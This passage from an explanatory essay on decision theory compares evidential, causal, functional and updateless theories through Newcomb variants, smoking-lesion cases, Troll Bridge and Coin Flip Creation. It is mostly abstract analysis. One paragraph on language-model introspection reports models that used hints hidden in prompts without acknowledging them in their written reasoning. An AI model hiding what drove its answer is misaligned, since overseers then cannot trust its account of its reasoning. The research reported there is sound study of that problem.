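Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's strategy but not the random draw. An agent that knows it will one-box with 99% probability is confident that the million is there. It is equally confident if the draw comes out as two-boxing, so it expects $1,000 more from two-boxing. The only stable strategy under either theory is to two-box as often as exploration allows. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the EDT agent loses its usual advantage. It also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself if the copy uses a separate source of randomness.

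EDT still one-boxes if the predictor also foresees the draw. The box's contents then correlate with the act even when the agent knows its strategy, so the third assumption fails unless the contents count as an effect of the act.

An evidentialist who favours one-boxing can object that Demski's agent should score strategies, rather than acts given a strategy it already knows. One-boxing would then be strong evidence of the million and would win easily. Demski replies that an agent can't know its strategy and also condition on having a different one, because the alternatives have probability zero. He admits that this reply is too quick. An agent that is still choosing a strategy doesn't yet know which one it will choose, and the theorem gives an evidentialist no reason to wait until it does. Demski isn't happy with two-boxing either. He thinks Newcomb's problem needs updateless reasoning or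 some form of bargaining, not just a refinement of EDT or CDT.

### Causes that act after the decision

The third assumption also fails when a cause affects the act after the agent has decided, as with the slips in Armendt's objection to Eells. Suppose the lesion has no influence on anyone's decision but sometimes makes people light up by accident. Of 1,000 people who have decided to abstain, 200 have the lesion. If 3% of carriers and 1% of the others slip, 6 carriers and 8 other people smoke. The probability of the lesion is then 0.43 given smoking and 0.197 given abstaining. EDT scores smoking at −33 and abstaining at −20, so someone who follows EDT and has decided to abstain would stand by that decision. CDT still favours smoking by 10.

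Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" to restore agreement between the theories. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to the act. Suppose a predictor can foresee even random draws. Learning that the box is full makes one-boxing more likely, so a CDT agent that obeys the law must treat its choice as a cause of the box being full. It therefore one-boxes, as an EDT agent does. The law doesn't apply to the lesion in Demski's robot case, because a robot that already knows its strategy wouldn't change its prediction about its act if it learned its type.

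The law has a strange consequence for accidental smoking, where learning that one has the lesion raises the chance of a slip from 1.4% to 3%. Someone who obeyed the law would therefore have to treat a lesion they were born with as an effect of lighting a cigarette, and even CDT would tell them to abstain. Demski suggests that when the influence is like a trembling hand, it may lie "downstream" of the decision. But this makes the theories agree only by changing the causal graph so that CDT gives EDT's answer, and a defender of CDT has little reason to accept the change.

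Demski later tried to support the third assumption, which he called the hardest to accept, by considering how agents learn. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he describes a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying, so the agent always gets 0. A CDT agent might still believe each time that the other move would have won 1. It comes to expect about 0.5 from either move, so it turns down an offer of 0.25 to sit out. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing and accepts the offer. Demski argues that an agent shouldn't hold beliefs about the results of its acts that experience could systematically correct. If an agent meets this standard, its causal expectations will match its evidential ones.

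He adds the qualification that experience can correct only beliefs about acts the agent keeps performing. In XOR Blackmail, a CDT agent refuses to pay and an EDT agent pays. Each correctly forecasts the outcome of the act it chooses, but neither learns about the other act. The argument doesn't settle the accidental-smoking case either. If everyone decided to smoke and slips were rare, about 20% of smokers would get cancer, as a CDT agent would expect.

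### Deliberation as a process

The theorem assumes that the agent already knows its strategy. Eells and Jeffrey hoped that ordinary deliberation would bring an EDT agent to that point, but Skyrms argued in the 1980s that deliberation might stop too early. In Huttegger's account of the objection, *p* is the probability that the agent gives to its own two-boxing. As the agent deliberates, *p* rises when two-boxing has the higher EDT score and falls when one-boxing does. Skyrms takes from Eells and Jeffrey the idea that the act stops being evidence about the million as the agent becomes sure what it will do, so the gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

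EDT favours one-boxing as long as this gap is above 0.001. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2*p*(1 − *p*), so it is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided. As the agent leans towards one-boxing, *p* falls and the gap narrows. When *p* reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts score the same, so deliberation stops. The agent is now 99.97% sure that it will one-box, but in Skyrms's words is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It reaches two-boxing only if it started at least 99.97% sure of two-boxing.

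Eells answered with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT, because that urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences about outcomes.

Huttegger's own solution is to let the gap close as the agent reflects on its motives, however sure it is about its act. An agent that reaches a tie at 0.001 has no reason to stop there, because its act is still evidence and it may have more to learn about itself. As it continues, the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better option, and *p* starts to rise. Huttegger shows that under broad conditions, and from nearly any starting point, the agent becomes certain that it will two-box, even if the gap never closes completely. But if the predictor knows things about the agent that reflection can't reveal, the gap may stay above 0.001 and the agent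 may one-box.

Huttegger has removed Skyrms's obstacle, but he assumes that reflection eliminates the correlation, which critics of the tickle defence doubt. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Saira Khan grants this assumption and shows that the two theories can still disagree.

Khan's example is an old problem in which Death announces that he will come for a traveller, Tereza, the next day. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving is worth 10, dying 0, and fleeing costs 1. Let *x* be the probability that Death goes to Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and *y* the probability that he goes there given that she flees. EDT scores the acts as follows:

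Staying: 10x

Fleeing: 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

The two scores are equal when *x* + *y* = 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, they are equal when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001. Reflection brings the two probabilities closer together, so in Newcomb's problem it must eventually change EDT's verdict from one-boxing to two-boxing. In Tereza's case, if *x* and *y* approach each other at the same rate, their sum stays the same, and so does the verdict. With a 99% reliable Death, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99 before reflection, so staying scores 0.1 and fleeing scores −0.9. After reflection both probabilities are 0.5, staying scores 5 and fleeing scores 4, so Tereza still stays.

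A CDT agent that deliberates as Joyce describes ends up with a mixed strategy instead. It stops when Death has a 0.45 chance of being in Aleppo, which means fleeing with a probability of about 0.45. (Khan gives 0.474, roughly the result if dying in Aleppo is worth 0 instead of −1.) An EDT agent can reach the same mixture by moving *x* and *y* only if the two change at different speeds and the scores become equal exactly when the probability of fleeing reaches about 0.45. Otherwise the agent has to start at that mixture. Khan reasonably calls this forced.

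Demski's theorem still holds for Tereza if Death can foresee her strategy but not a random draw. Under both theories, the mixture is then acceptable and staying for certain is not. Khan's Tereza can stay because she ends up sure of staying while still thinking that Death is equally likely to be in either city. That combination doesn't fit well with her belief that he predicts reliably. Demski's agent infers where Death will be from its own strategy, an inference that Huttegger's conditions don't require.

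Skyrms proves a more general limit on agreement. He imagines a "nice demon" who never errs and rewards the agent for doing what he predicted. The agent gets 1 for the first act if the demon predicted it, 2 for the second if he predicted that, and nothing otherwise. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, so it always favours the second. But if the agent settles on the first act, it is then sure that the demon predicted that act, so CDT values the acts at 1 and 0 and favours the first.

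Deliberation can't remove this disagreement without making the agent incoherent. The agent starts out certain that the demon won't err, so it would be willing to give away a bet that pays $1 if the demon errs. If deliberation alone then made it less certain, it would be willing to pay to get the bet back, and it would lose money whether or not the demon erred. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. In Demski's terms, the act correlates with the prediction even when the agent knows its strategy. This violates the third assumption unless the prediction counts as an effect.

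### Would a well-built agent have hidden influences?

Demski had to rob his robots of introspection to make EDT and CDT disagree, so he looked for hidden influences that might arise naturally.

A cosmic ray that strikes a computer is an obvious example, because the program can't observe it directly. Demski thinks the right protection is to repeat calculations and keep backup copies, whichever decision theory the program uses. CDT may even do harm, because a program that is about to do something bizarre has evidence that it is malfunctioning, and CDT discards this evidence. Ratifiability would take the evidence into account. An act that strongly indicated a malfunction would be unstable, because a program that learned it was about to perform the act would prefer to shut down. Demski doubts that this would help much in practice, since the ray may corrupt the calculation meant to detect the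 problem.

The consistency of the agent's own logic is a more troubling example, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. The post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that reasons with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent chooses between two acts. The first yields 10 if those axioms are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first act only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

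Mathematicians are confident that the axioms are consistent, so the first act should pay 10. But the agent can reason that if it takes the first act, it must have found a proof that the act pays 10. It could then also prove that it takes the act, and so that it gets 10, which happens only if the axioms are consistent. The axioms would then prove their own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. So the agent proves that if it takes the first act, the axioms are inconsistent and it gets 0. It therefore takes the second act and gets 5.

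*Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story in which a troll blows up a bridge if someone crosses it for a bad reason, with inconsistency in the role of the lesion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign that its axioms are inconsistent, although crossing couldn't make them so. CDT seems to give the better advice here, provided that consistency counts as a cause of the decision. But the law of logical causality appears to require the agent to treat consistency as an effect of crossing, because whether the axioms are consistent affects how likely the agent is to cross. When a commenter raised this, Demski agreed that it seems to be a problem for the law. A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, notes that an agent that reasons more loosely may fail to find the damaging proof and so cross safely. Relying on this is uncomfortable, though, because improving the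 agent's logic would then make its decisions worse.

Some proposed designs also prevent an agent from predicting itself. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that can prove which act it will take does something else. This keeps all of its options possible, so it can reason about each without contradiction, but it conflicts with Demski's second assumption. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner who knew that their policy was to refuse would infer from the letter that the house had termites and that paying now couldn't help. One who knew that their policy was to pay would infer that there were no termites and that they could safely keep the $1,000. If the predictor foresees policies but not random departures from them, refusing is the only ratifiable choice. A homeowner bound by the chicken rule can't work out what they will do but knows that the predictor has. Their act is still evidence about termites,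 so under EDT they pay.

The environment can make self-prediction impossible too. Demski gives the example of an offer to pay an agent $100 minus an amount that depends on how strongly it expected the act it takes. The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further, arguing that agents can't assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. If he is right, Demski's second assumption is never met, but EDT as usually formulated can't be applied either. Joyce replies that an agent can assign such probabilities, and that they needn't follow its past record, because making a decision gives it new evidence about what it will do.

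In 2017, Demski guessed that advanced AI would face no fundamental barrier to introspection, citing mathematical results on how systems can reason about themselves. Experiments on language models have given mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Foreseeing one's own choices in this way is close to what Demski's theorem requires. Models are less reliable when they report the causes of their choices. When researchers hid hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted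 concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models to report on their internal states. The models sometimes answered accurately, which the paper takes as evidence of a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cautions that a model can pass many tests of this kind just by detecting that something is abnormal. Its researchers varied models' internal signals during training, and the models' reports then depended on the signals themselves.

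## What if the common cause installs the whole decision theory?

In most of the cases so far, the agent's decision theory is taken as given, and the question is how the agent should respond to a hidden cause. But the hidden cause could also determine which theory the agent follows. The agent's answer to the problem would then be an effect of the cause the agent is reasoning about.

### The two-boxing gene

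Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* adds a gene to Newcomb's problem. In this version, a study has found that most people who take both boxes in similar problems have a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't. The predictor, usually called Omega, looks only at the agent's DNA, without modeling the agent's reasoning, and puts the million in the opaque box if the agent lacks the gene.

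Suppose 90% of two-boxers have the gene and 10% of one-boxers do. For an EDT agent that takes itself to be typical, the expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 and that of two-boxing is $101,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change its DNA.

Oesterheld points out that Omega does little here except turn a gene into money. Without Omega, the causal graph is the same as in the smoking lesion:

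choice ← gene → money

Yet he expected most of his readers to take one box, although most people think one should smoke. He suspected that people read extra details into the medical stories, such as a craving the smoker has already noticed.

The story also doesn't explain why the gene correlates with the choice. The gene might give people a vague inclination that careful reasoning can override, or it might affect the reasoning itself. The study's subjects may have chosen without knowing about any gene. Oesterheld suggested that the researchers could tell the subjects that an earlier study existed, so that their situation would match the agent's.

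### How a study can stand in for a simulation

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, found a gap in the problem. If Omega learned from a study which genes go with which choices, the study's result depends on what its participants decided, and some of them may run the same decision procedure as the agent.

Suppose Omega surveys 1,000 people and looks for the gene most common among the two-boxers. Of the 1,000, 600 have gene G and run the agent's procedure. Another 200 have gene H, which compels them to take both boxes, and the remaining 200 have a gene that compels them to take one.

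| The shared procedure recommends | Two-boxers in the survey | Gene that Omega looks for | Each person with G gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 600 with G, 200 with H | G | $1,000 |
| One box | 200 with H | H | $1,000,000 |

Whether Omega counts G as the two-boxing gene depends on which choice the procedure outputs, even though Omega never simulates anyone. Dai concluded that a UDT agent could ensure that its genes correlated with one-boxing by committing to one-box.

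His conclusion depends on how Omega picks the gene. If Omega had picked one at random from the whole human genome and happened to pick G, the number of full boxes would be the same whatever the procedure recommended, and two-boxing would gain $1,000. Dai thought this version was closer to the medical stories, in which a gene happens to affect both a habit and a disease and nobody chose it for that reason. Oesterheld wondered whether the random version was still a Newcomb problem, since Omega would nearly always pick a gene that had nothing to do with boxes.

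A study can provide evidence without involving the agent's own procedure. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor surveys a population and makes the same forecast for everybody, filling every opaque box if most people take one box and none if most take two. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 90% or 10%, but not which. A participant who thinks both are equally likely and regards themselves as typical should be 90% sure that the box is full if they take one box and 90% sure that it is empty if they take two. EDT recommends one-boxing on the figures above. Neal recommends two-boxing, because one more person's choice can't affect a survey that is already complete.

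Neal and Dai are considering different kinds of similarity. If the people in the survey share only a category with the agent, such as nationality or height, the agent's decision is at most evidence about theirs. If they use the same decision procedure as the agent, a UDT agent regards their choices and its own as outputs of the same calculation.

In either case the agent must not know too much. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty, and both EDT and CDT recommend taking both. An agent that knew it had the two-boxing gene would be in the same position.

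### The coin

In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), Johannes Treutlein tries to close Dai's gap with a case he calls the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which nobody studies or simulates anyone. An agent faces the usual two boxes, and Omega, which never errs or lies, tells the agent that Omega created it after flipping a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the opaque box and built the agent to take one box in this very problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and built the agent to take both. Treutlein leaves open whether Omega installed EDT or CDT, or added a single fixed rule to an otherwise messy human brain.

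Only two outcomes are possible. Either the coin landed heads and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, or the coin landed tails and the agent takes both and gets $1,000. An EDT agent compares these two sums and takes one box. It would still do so if Omega's agents did what Omega intended only 51% of the time, because the expected payoff would be $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing.

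A CDT agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 whichever act it considers. It then expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing, so it takes both boxes.

Treutlein thinks that theories based on logical dependence, such as FDT, would also recommend taking both boxes. A coin, like a lesion, doesn't calculate anything. The agent may have logical uncertainty about what its procedure will recommend, but any uncertainty about how the coin landed is about a physical event.

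The gap may not be completely closed, though. The coin alone determines where the money goes, but to build a one-boxer, Omega has to know which procedures lead to one-boxing. Whether Omega would install a procedure after heads or after tails therefore depends on what the procedure recommends, which is one reason people disagree about UDT's answer.

### Does EDT win?

Treutlein argues for EDT on the grounds that agents who take one box become millionaires and agents who take both don't. This is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, but here Omega assigns the money and the disposition together, before there is an agent whose choice it could respond to. Suppose Omega makes 1,000 agents and flips a coin for each. After heads it fills the opaque box and installs EDT, and after tails it leaves the box empty and installs CDT. About 500 EDT agents will be rich and about 500 CDT agents won't be, but Omega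 would have filled the same number of boxes whichever theories it had installed.

Neal discusses a similar case, in which a smoking lesion affects people's decision rule. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational to us get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. A gene that affects both thinking and cancer could explain this. Neal doubts that we would then try to avoid cancer by doing things we considered irrational, and wonders whether we even could. A smoker who is asked why they are dying if they are so smart can answer that they have the lesion through no fault of their own. A two-boxer in Coin Flip Creation can likewise answer that the result of the coin flip was not their fault.

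The smoker can't so easily criticise the abstainer in return. In the ordinary smoking lesion, an abstainer could have done better by smoking. Neal observes that if people without the lesion tend to find the case for abstaining convincing, they could have done better only by an unusual effort of reasoning. A one-boxer in Coin Flip Creation is even harder to criticise, because Omega built it to one-box and no effort could have got it the extra $1,000.

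Replying to a commenter, Treutlein uses this to criticise CDT for comparing one-boxing with an impossible outcome, in which the agent takes both boxes and the million is there. EDT compares two complete histories, both possible. The commenter answered that a thermostat, given its sensor, also will do only one thing and still affects the room's temperature. Every theory supposes that the agent could take any available act, so the point doesn't favour one theory over another. Treutlein agreed.

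He also considers an agent that cares equally about everyone Omega creates. Suppose the coin lands heads in half of many parallel worlds and tails in the other half. The agent should then be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. Whatever it chooses, half of those Omega creates will take one box and half will take both, so its choice reveals only which half it belongs to. An EDT agent prefers one-boxing here only if it would rather the million were in its own world than in its counterpart's.

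Another commenter objects that the same form of argument could be used to reject EDT. Treutlein starts from the judgement that one-boxing is correct here and concludes that EDT is correct in medical cases too. Someone could instead start from the judgement that patients shouldn't choose treatments based on non-causal correlations, and conclude that EDT is wrong. Treutlein hopes that the coin will make one-boxing seem right even to people who would smoke. Perhaps one-boxing does seem right to them, but they may be reacting to Omega, which in most stories predicts what people will do, rather than to the coin.

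### The second version

Treutlein then changes one detail. Omega flips the coin and builds the agent as before, but it doesn't fill the box yet. It first simulates the agent's decision, and puts in the million only if the simulated agent takes one box. The two versions have different causal graphs:

Version 1: choice ← procedure ← coin → money

Version 2: coin → procedure → choice, and procedure → simulation → money

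The same two outcomes are possible, with the same probabilities, so EDT gives the same scores. FDT now recommends one-boxing because the simulation computes the same function as the agent, and Treutlein thinks UDT probably would too. He finds it confusing that the best decision should change even though the correlation between choice and money stays the same.

Neal's work suggests why even a CDT agent might change its mind. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate a participant's thoughts. If the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, as functionalists believe, the simulation would have experiences just like the real participant's. A participant then couldn't tell whether it was real or simulated, and if it was simulated, its choice would cause the box to be full or empty.

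Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, and it cares how much the real agent gets. One-boxing has a 0.5 chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000, and two-boxing has a 0.5 chance of causing a gain of $1,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by $499,500. It would favour one-boxing even if the agent thought the chance that it was the simulation was only 0.2%. This argument does not apply to Version 1, because Version 1 has no simulation.

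So a causal theorist has no reason to find the difference confusing, because two situations can have the same statistics but different causal structures. Version 2 is a problem only for someone who thinks the correlation is all that matters.

### Is there anything to decide?

Many people who hear about Coin Flip Creation say that the agent has no choice. A 2022 reply to Treutlein argues from this that neither version is a proper decision problem. If the coin landed heads, Omega has made the agent a one-boxer, and if it landed tails, Omega has made it a two-boxer. Either way, the problem statement already contains the answer. The reply suggests asking instead which procedure the agent should run. This question makes sense in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that runs a one-boxing procedure will find the million, but in Coin Flip Creation the coin has already assigned the procedure.

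One reader of the reply added that we can normally imagine an agent asking us what to do and then doing it, whereas Omega's agents would ignore us. But the reply's author allowed that they could still be agents if Omega had given them a decision theory that produced the intended act, since this is how anyone would program an agent.

A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?* makes the objection with a story about three gurus who bring up orphans. One teaches CDT, one EDT, and one logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each guru one of each kind. Both of the CDT guru's children try to take two boxes. One succeeds, and the other finds that it has somehow taken one box and won the million. Both of the EDT guru's children try to take one box. One succeeds, and the other ends up with both boxes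 and $1,000. Each guru's pair receives $1,001,000 in total, whatever the guru taught. The commenter concludes that the heads children's success can't be credited to EDT, because the problem has separated what the children do from what they intend.

Someone else objects that Omega can't put Bob, who always takes one box, into the problem, because if the coin lands tails, Omega has to create somebody else. We normally compare decision theories by giving the same problem to agents that follow different theories and seeing how they do. Here Omega has to match the theory to the coin. For example, if an agent following FDT would take both boxes in Version 1 and one box in Version 2, Omega can install FDT only after tails in Version 1 and only after heads in Version 2.

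Other problems exclude some agents too. Neal notes that if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, no forecast can be right about someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million but only the empty box on seeing that the million was missing. That excludes only people who would deliberately leave with nothing, whereas Coin Flip Creation excludes every agent with a settled answer from half of the problem. The complaint about Bob is therefore a good reason not to rank theories by their winnings here, but it doesn't show that an agent who hasn't yet worked out its answer has nothing to decide.

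### Treutlein's replies

Treutlein answers that everyone is in the position of Omega's agents. Physics determines what we do in Newcomb's problem just as much as in Coin Flip Creation, and knowing this doesn't help us decide. Even an agent that had read all of its own source code would have to treat its choice as open while deliberating, and would learn what its maker had arranged only by deciding.

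Treutlein thinks the story of the gurus overlooks Omega's ability to plan for them. If the gurus really change how the children decide, the children no longer do what Omega built them to do, and the correlation disappears. If the correlation survives, Omega must have allowed for the gurus, perhaps by building each child so that the "wrong" theory would fail to convince it. A tails child brought up on EDT would then come to reject EDT and take both boxes because it wanted to. Treutlein jokes that readers he hasn't convinced may be living in the tails world.

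He also asks us to imagine that the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast ten years ago and that the agent has since studied with a guru. The agent would feel just as free as if the forecast were ten minutes old, and would later find that the predictor had taken the guru into account. The commenter replied that the right choice depends on what the predictor worked out. If it forecast the agent's choice after studying, one-boxing is still correct. If it worked out only what the agent would have done ten years ago in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the forecast is no longer linked to the present decision and the agent should take both boxes.

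The worry about free choice is older than Coin Flip Creation. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), Joyce reports that Richard Jeffrey came to think Newcomb problems are not decisions. On Jeffrey's view, people who face them have so much evidence about how their acts correlate with the state of the world that they can't regard their choices as causes of what happens, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replies, much as he does to Levi, that the new evidence an agent creates by making up its mind can outweigh the old correlations. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* quotes Joyce's more general thesis that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

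This lets Omega's agent set aside the fact that half of all such agents take both boxes, but not what taking both boxes would indicate about the coin, which is the evidence that EDT and CDT treat differently. Joyce's answer also assumes that the agent will do what it decides to do, which isn't true of the gurus' children.

### Determined by reasoning, or whatever the reasoning

Treutlein is right that a choice can be determined and still be a choice. But an agent's reasoning may be what determines its act, or something else may determine the act however the agent reasons. The objection that there is nothing to decide applies only to the latter. (Determinism in general raises a further issue, which *Causal Decision Theory is false* explores with a bet on what the past caused the agent to do, and *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) argues that an agent's beliefs about such causes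 should affect whether it follows EDT or CDT.)

We can tell these apart by changing the agent's reasons. Suppose the transparent box held $2 million instead of $1,000. An agent in which Omega had installed EDT would take both boxes, because that would get it $2 million even if the opaque box were certain to be empty, while taking only the opaque box would get it at most $1 million. An agent with a fixed rule to take one box would still take one. In the original problem, both agents take one box and Omega has determined both acts equally, but only the EDT agent takes one box because of the payoffs.

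In Treutlein's description of the problem, Omega may have either installed a decision theory in the agent or added a fixed rule. Critics tend to imagine an agent with the fixed rule, while Treutlein tends to imagine one with an installed decision theory.

If Omega added a rule that overrides whatever the agent decides, the critics are right, and EDT and CDT agree. As with the cosmic ray, we have to distinguish the decision from the act. Both of the EDT guru's children decide to take one box, so that decision is no evidence about the coin, and it doesn't affect which boxes they end up taking. Under either theory, each possible decision has an expected value of $500,500. The act of taking one box is still good news, but the agent can't bring it about by deciding.

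If Omega installed a theory, the agent decides like anyone else, and EDT and CDT disagree. The case in which Omega controls which arguments the agent finds convincing is harder to classify. Omega might have foreseen the arguments the agent would meet and built the agent so that those arguments would lead it to take one box. A different argument could then have changed the agent's mind, and its reasoning still determines what it does. But if Omega made the agent immune to every argument for taking both boxes, deliberating could not change the agent's choice, and the result would be the same as with a fixed rule.

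A CDT agent that knows which theory it has can work out that it will take both boxes, so the coin must have landed tails and the opaque box must be empty. It still takes both boxes, since $1,000 is better than nothing. For an EDT agent that knows it will take one box, one-boxing isn't ratifiable, just as in Newcomb's problem. The agent can reply that if it took both boxes, the coin would have to have landed tails. But if it is certain both that Omega installs EDT only after heads and that two-boxing happens only after tails, it gives two-boxing a probability of zero, and EDT has no defined score for it. If it is slightly unsure of both claims, its decision depends on which one it would give up if it found that it had taken both boxes.

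## Do functional and updateless decision theory switch to the evidential verdict?

FDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT agents do, and smoke in the ordinary smoking lesion, as CDT agents do. Isaacs and Levinstein cite the agreement between FDT and EDT on Newcomb's problem when they argue that the problem doesn't show what is wrong with EDT. FDT can agree with a different theory in each case because a predictor works out what the agent's function outputs and a lesion doesn't. This difference between predictors and lesions is harder to see when the lesion acts on the function or determines which function the agent has.

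### How FDT treats the ordinary lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments. One is to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other is not to smoke, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the commitment to one-box, because this causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. It turns down the commitment not to smoke, because this wouldn't improve its chance of survival. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even to a CDT agent.

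In their version of the lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Carriers have a 99% chance of cancer and other people a 1% chance. The lesion also determines whether the agent likes smoking or slightly dislikes it, so there are two functions that an FDT agent might be running, and the agent can't tell which one it has. Let *p* be the probability of the lesion, and *q* the probability that the function of people without the lesion recommends smoking. An agent with the smoke-liking function scores its options like this:

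Smoking: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Abstaining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The terms in (1 − *p*) are the same on both lines because people without the lesion don't run this function, so its output can't affect what they do. The probability of the lesion is also the same on both lines. Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, or $200 if 20% of people have the lesion, so the agent smokes.

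The other function recommends abstaining, so *q* is 0. In a population of FDT agents, every carrier smokes and nobody else does. Smoking is therefore a perfect sign of the lesion, yet FDT still recommends it to carriers. Yudkowsky and Soares share Demski's complaint that the usual statistics don't fit a population of EDT agents. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

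Surprisingly, the same method gets smoke-lovers to smoke in both Demski's and Treutlein's versions of the robot problem, regardless of how many of the others smoke. A smoke-lover's function controls only smoke-lovers, and the hunter destroys all of them. With equal numbers of each type, smoking adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the smoke-lover's score in both versions. CDT scored smoking at −40 in Treutlein's version because it included a loss of 90 for a smoke-lover that the hunter spares. FDT leaves out this loss because the robots that the hunter spares run the other function.

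This success is a little suspicious, because the calculation has to set the output of the right function even though, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent cannot tell by introspection which function's output it is setting. If the agent could identify its function, it would know that it had the lesion. If it could only set the output of "whichever function I am running", it would have to imagine both types of agent acting alike. Smoking would then score −40 in Treutlein's version, as it does under CDT, and the smoke-lovers would abstain. The agent would still smoke in Demski's version and in the ordinary lesion problem.

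### Lesions that change the act but not the function

Now suppose that everyone runs the same function and the lesion interferes afterwards. Half of the carriers smoke regardless of the function's output, and everyone else acts on that output. The payoffs are the same as before, and 200 people in 1,000 have the lesion.

If the function outputs abstaining, 100 carriers smoke anyway and the population averages −19. If it outputs smoking, everyone smokes and the average is −10. Two hundred people get cancer in either case, so FDT recommends smoking.

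In a population that tries to abstain, anyone who smokes must have the lesion, so the act of smoking is evidence of the lesion. But the decision function has the same output for carriers and non-carriers, so its output is not evidence about the lesion. Updateless EDT gives the same verdict as FDT here, provided that the "policy" it conditions on is the function's output and not the resulting behaviour.

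FDT treats the cosmic ray the same way. Suppose someone tells an FDT agent that it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck it. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent will take the $100 anyway and so prove the warning false. An EDT agent that believes the warning takes the $1, so the warning remains true.

### Lesions that install a function the agent recognises

A lesion could also affect which function people have. Suppose it makes people more likely to run function G than function H because of how G is built, regardless of what G recommends about smoking.

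This resembles the earlier case of impulsive and steady people. An agent that knows which function it runs already has whatever evidence this knowledge gives about the lesion, so smoking scores 10 more than abstaining under either function. FDT recommends smoking, and so does EDT if the agent doesn't expect its slips to correlate with the lesion.

UDT assumes this kind of self-knowledge. Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, memories and sensory data. Such an agent can recognise G as its own program.

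However, an agent can read its program without yet knowing what the program will output. If the lesion had installed the program because of its output, the agent could still learn something new from its choice.

### Lesions that select a function by its output

In Coin Flip Creation, Omega selects procedures in this way. A procedure's output has no effect on the coin or the money, but it determines whether Omega can use the procedure after heads or after tails.

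Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent comparing two acts should imagine changes in everything that depends on its function's output, and in nothing else. This rule seems to keep the coin fixed but to require a change in whether Omega installs FDT after heads or after tails. Many people leave out that change. They assume that Omega has installed FDT, vary only FDT's output, and conclude, as CDT does, that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If Omega's choice of what to install can vary too, an FDT agent that one-boxes exists only after heads and gets $1,000,000, and one that two-boxes exists only after tails and gets $1,000.

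FDT already reasons in this second way about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an agent that sees the million considers what would follow if its function recommended taking both boxes. The predictor would probably have left out the million, so the agent would have seen an empty box and its brain would not be doing this calculation. The agent therefore treats its output as affecting whether it is in its present situation.

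In the transparent version, though, the forecast also determines whether the million is there, so a one-boxing policy makes the same person richer. In Coin Flip Creation, the million is there after heads whatever FDT recommends, and FDT's output affects only who is there to collect it.

### Three readings of updateless decision theory

UDT's answer is even less settled. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory's main calculation as a formula. For each policy *f*, the agent computes:

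EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

*E* stands for a way events could turn out, U(E) for its utility, and M(f, E) for the weight the agent gives to *E* if it implements *f*.

The formula doesn't specify where M comes from. In Coin Flip Creation, the answer depends on whether M keeps the coin at 50-50 whatever the agent does or ties the coin to the agent's output. The reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* says that nobody has yet properly formalised logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts such as what an algorithm will output. So people who accept the formula can still disagree about what UDT recommends.

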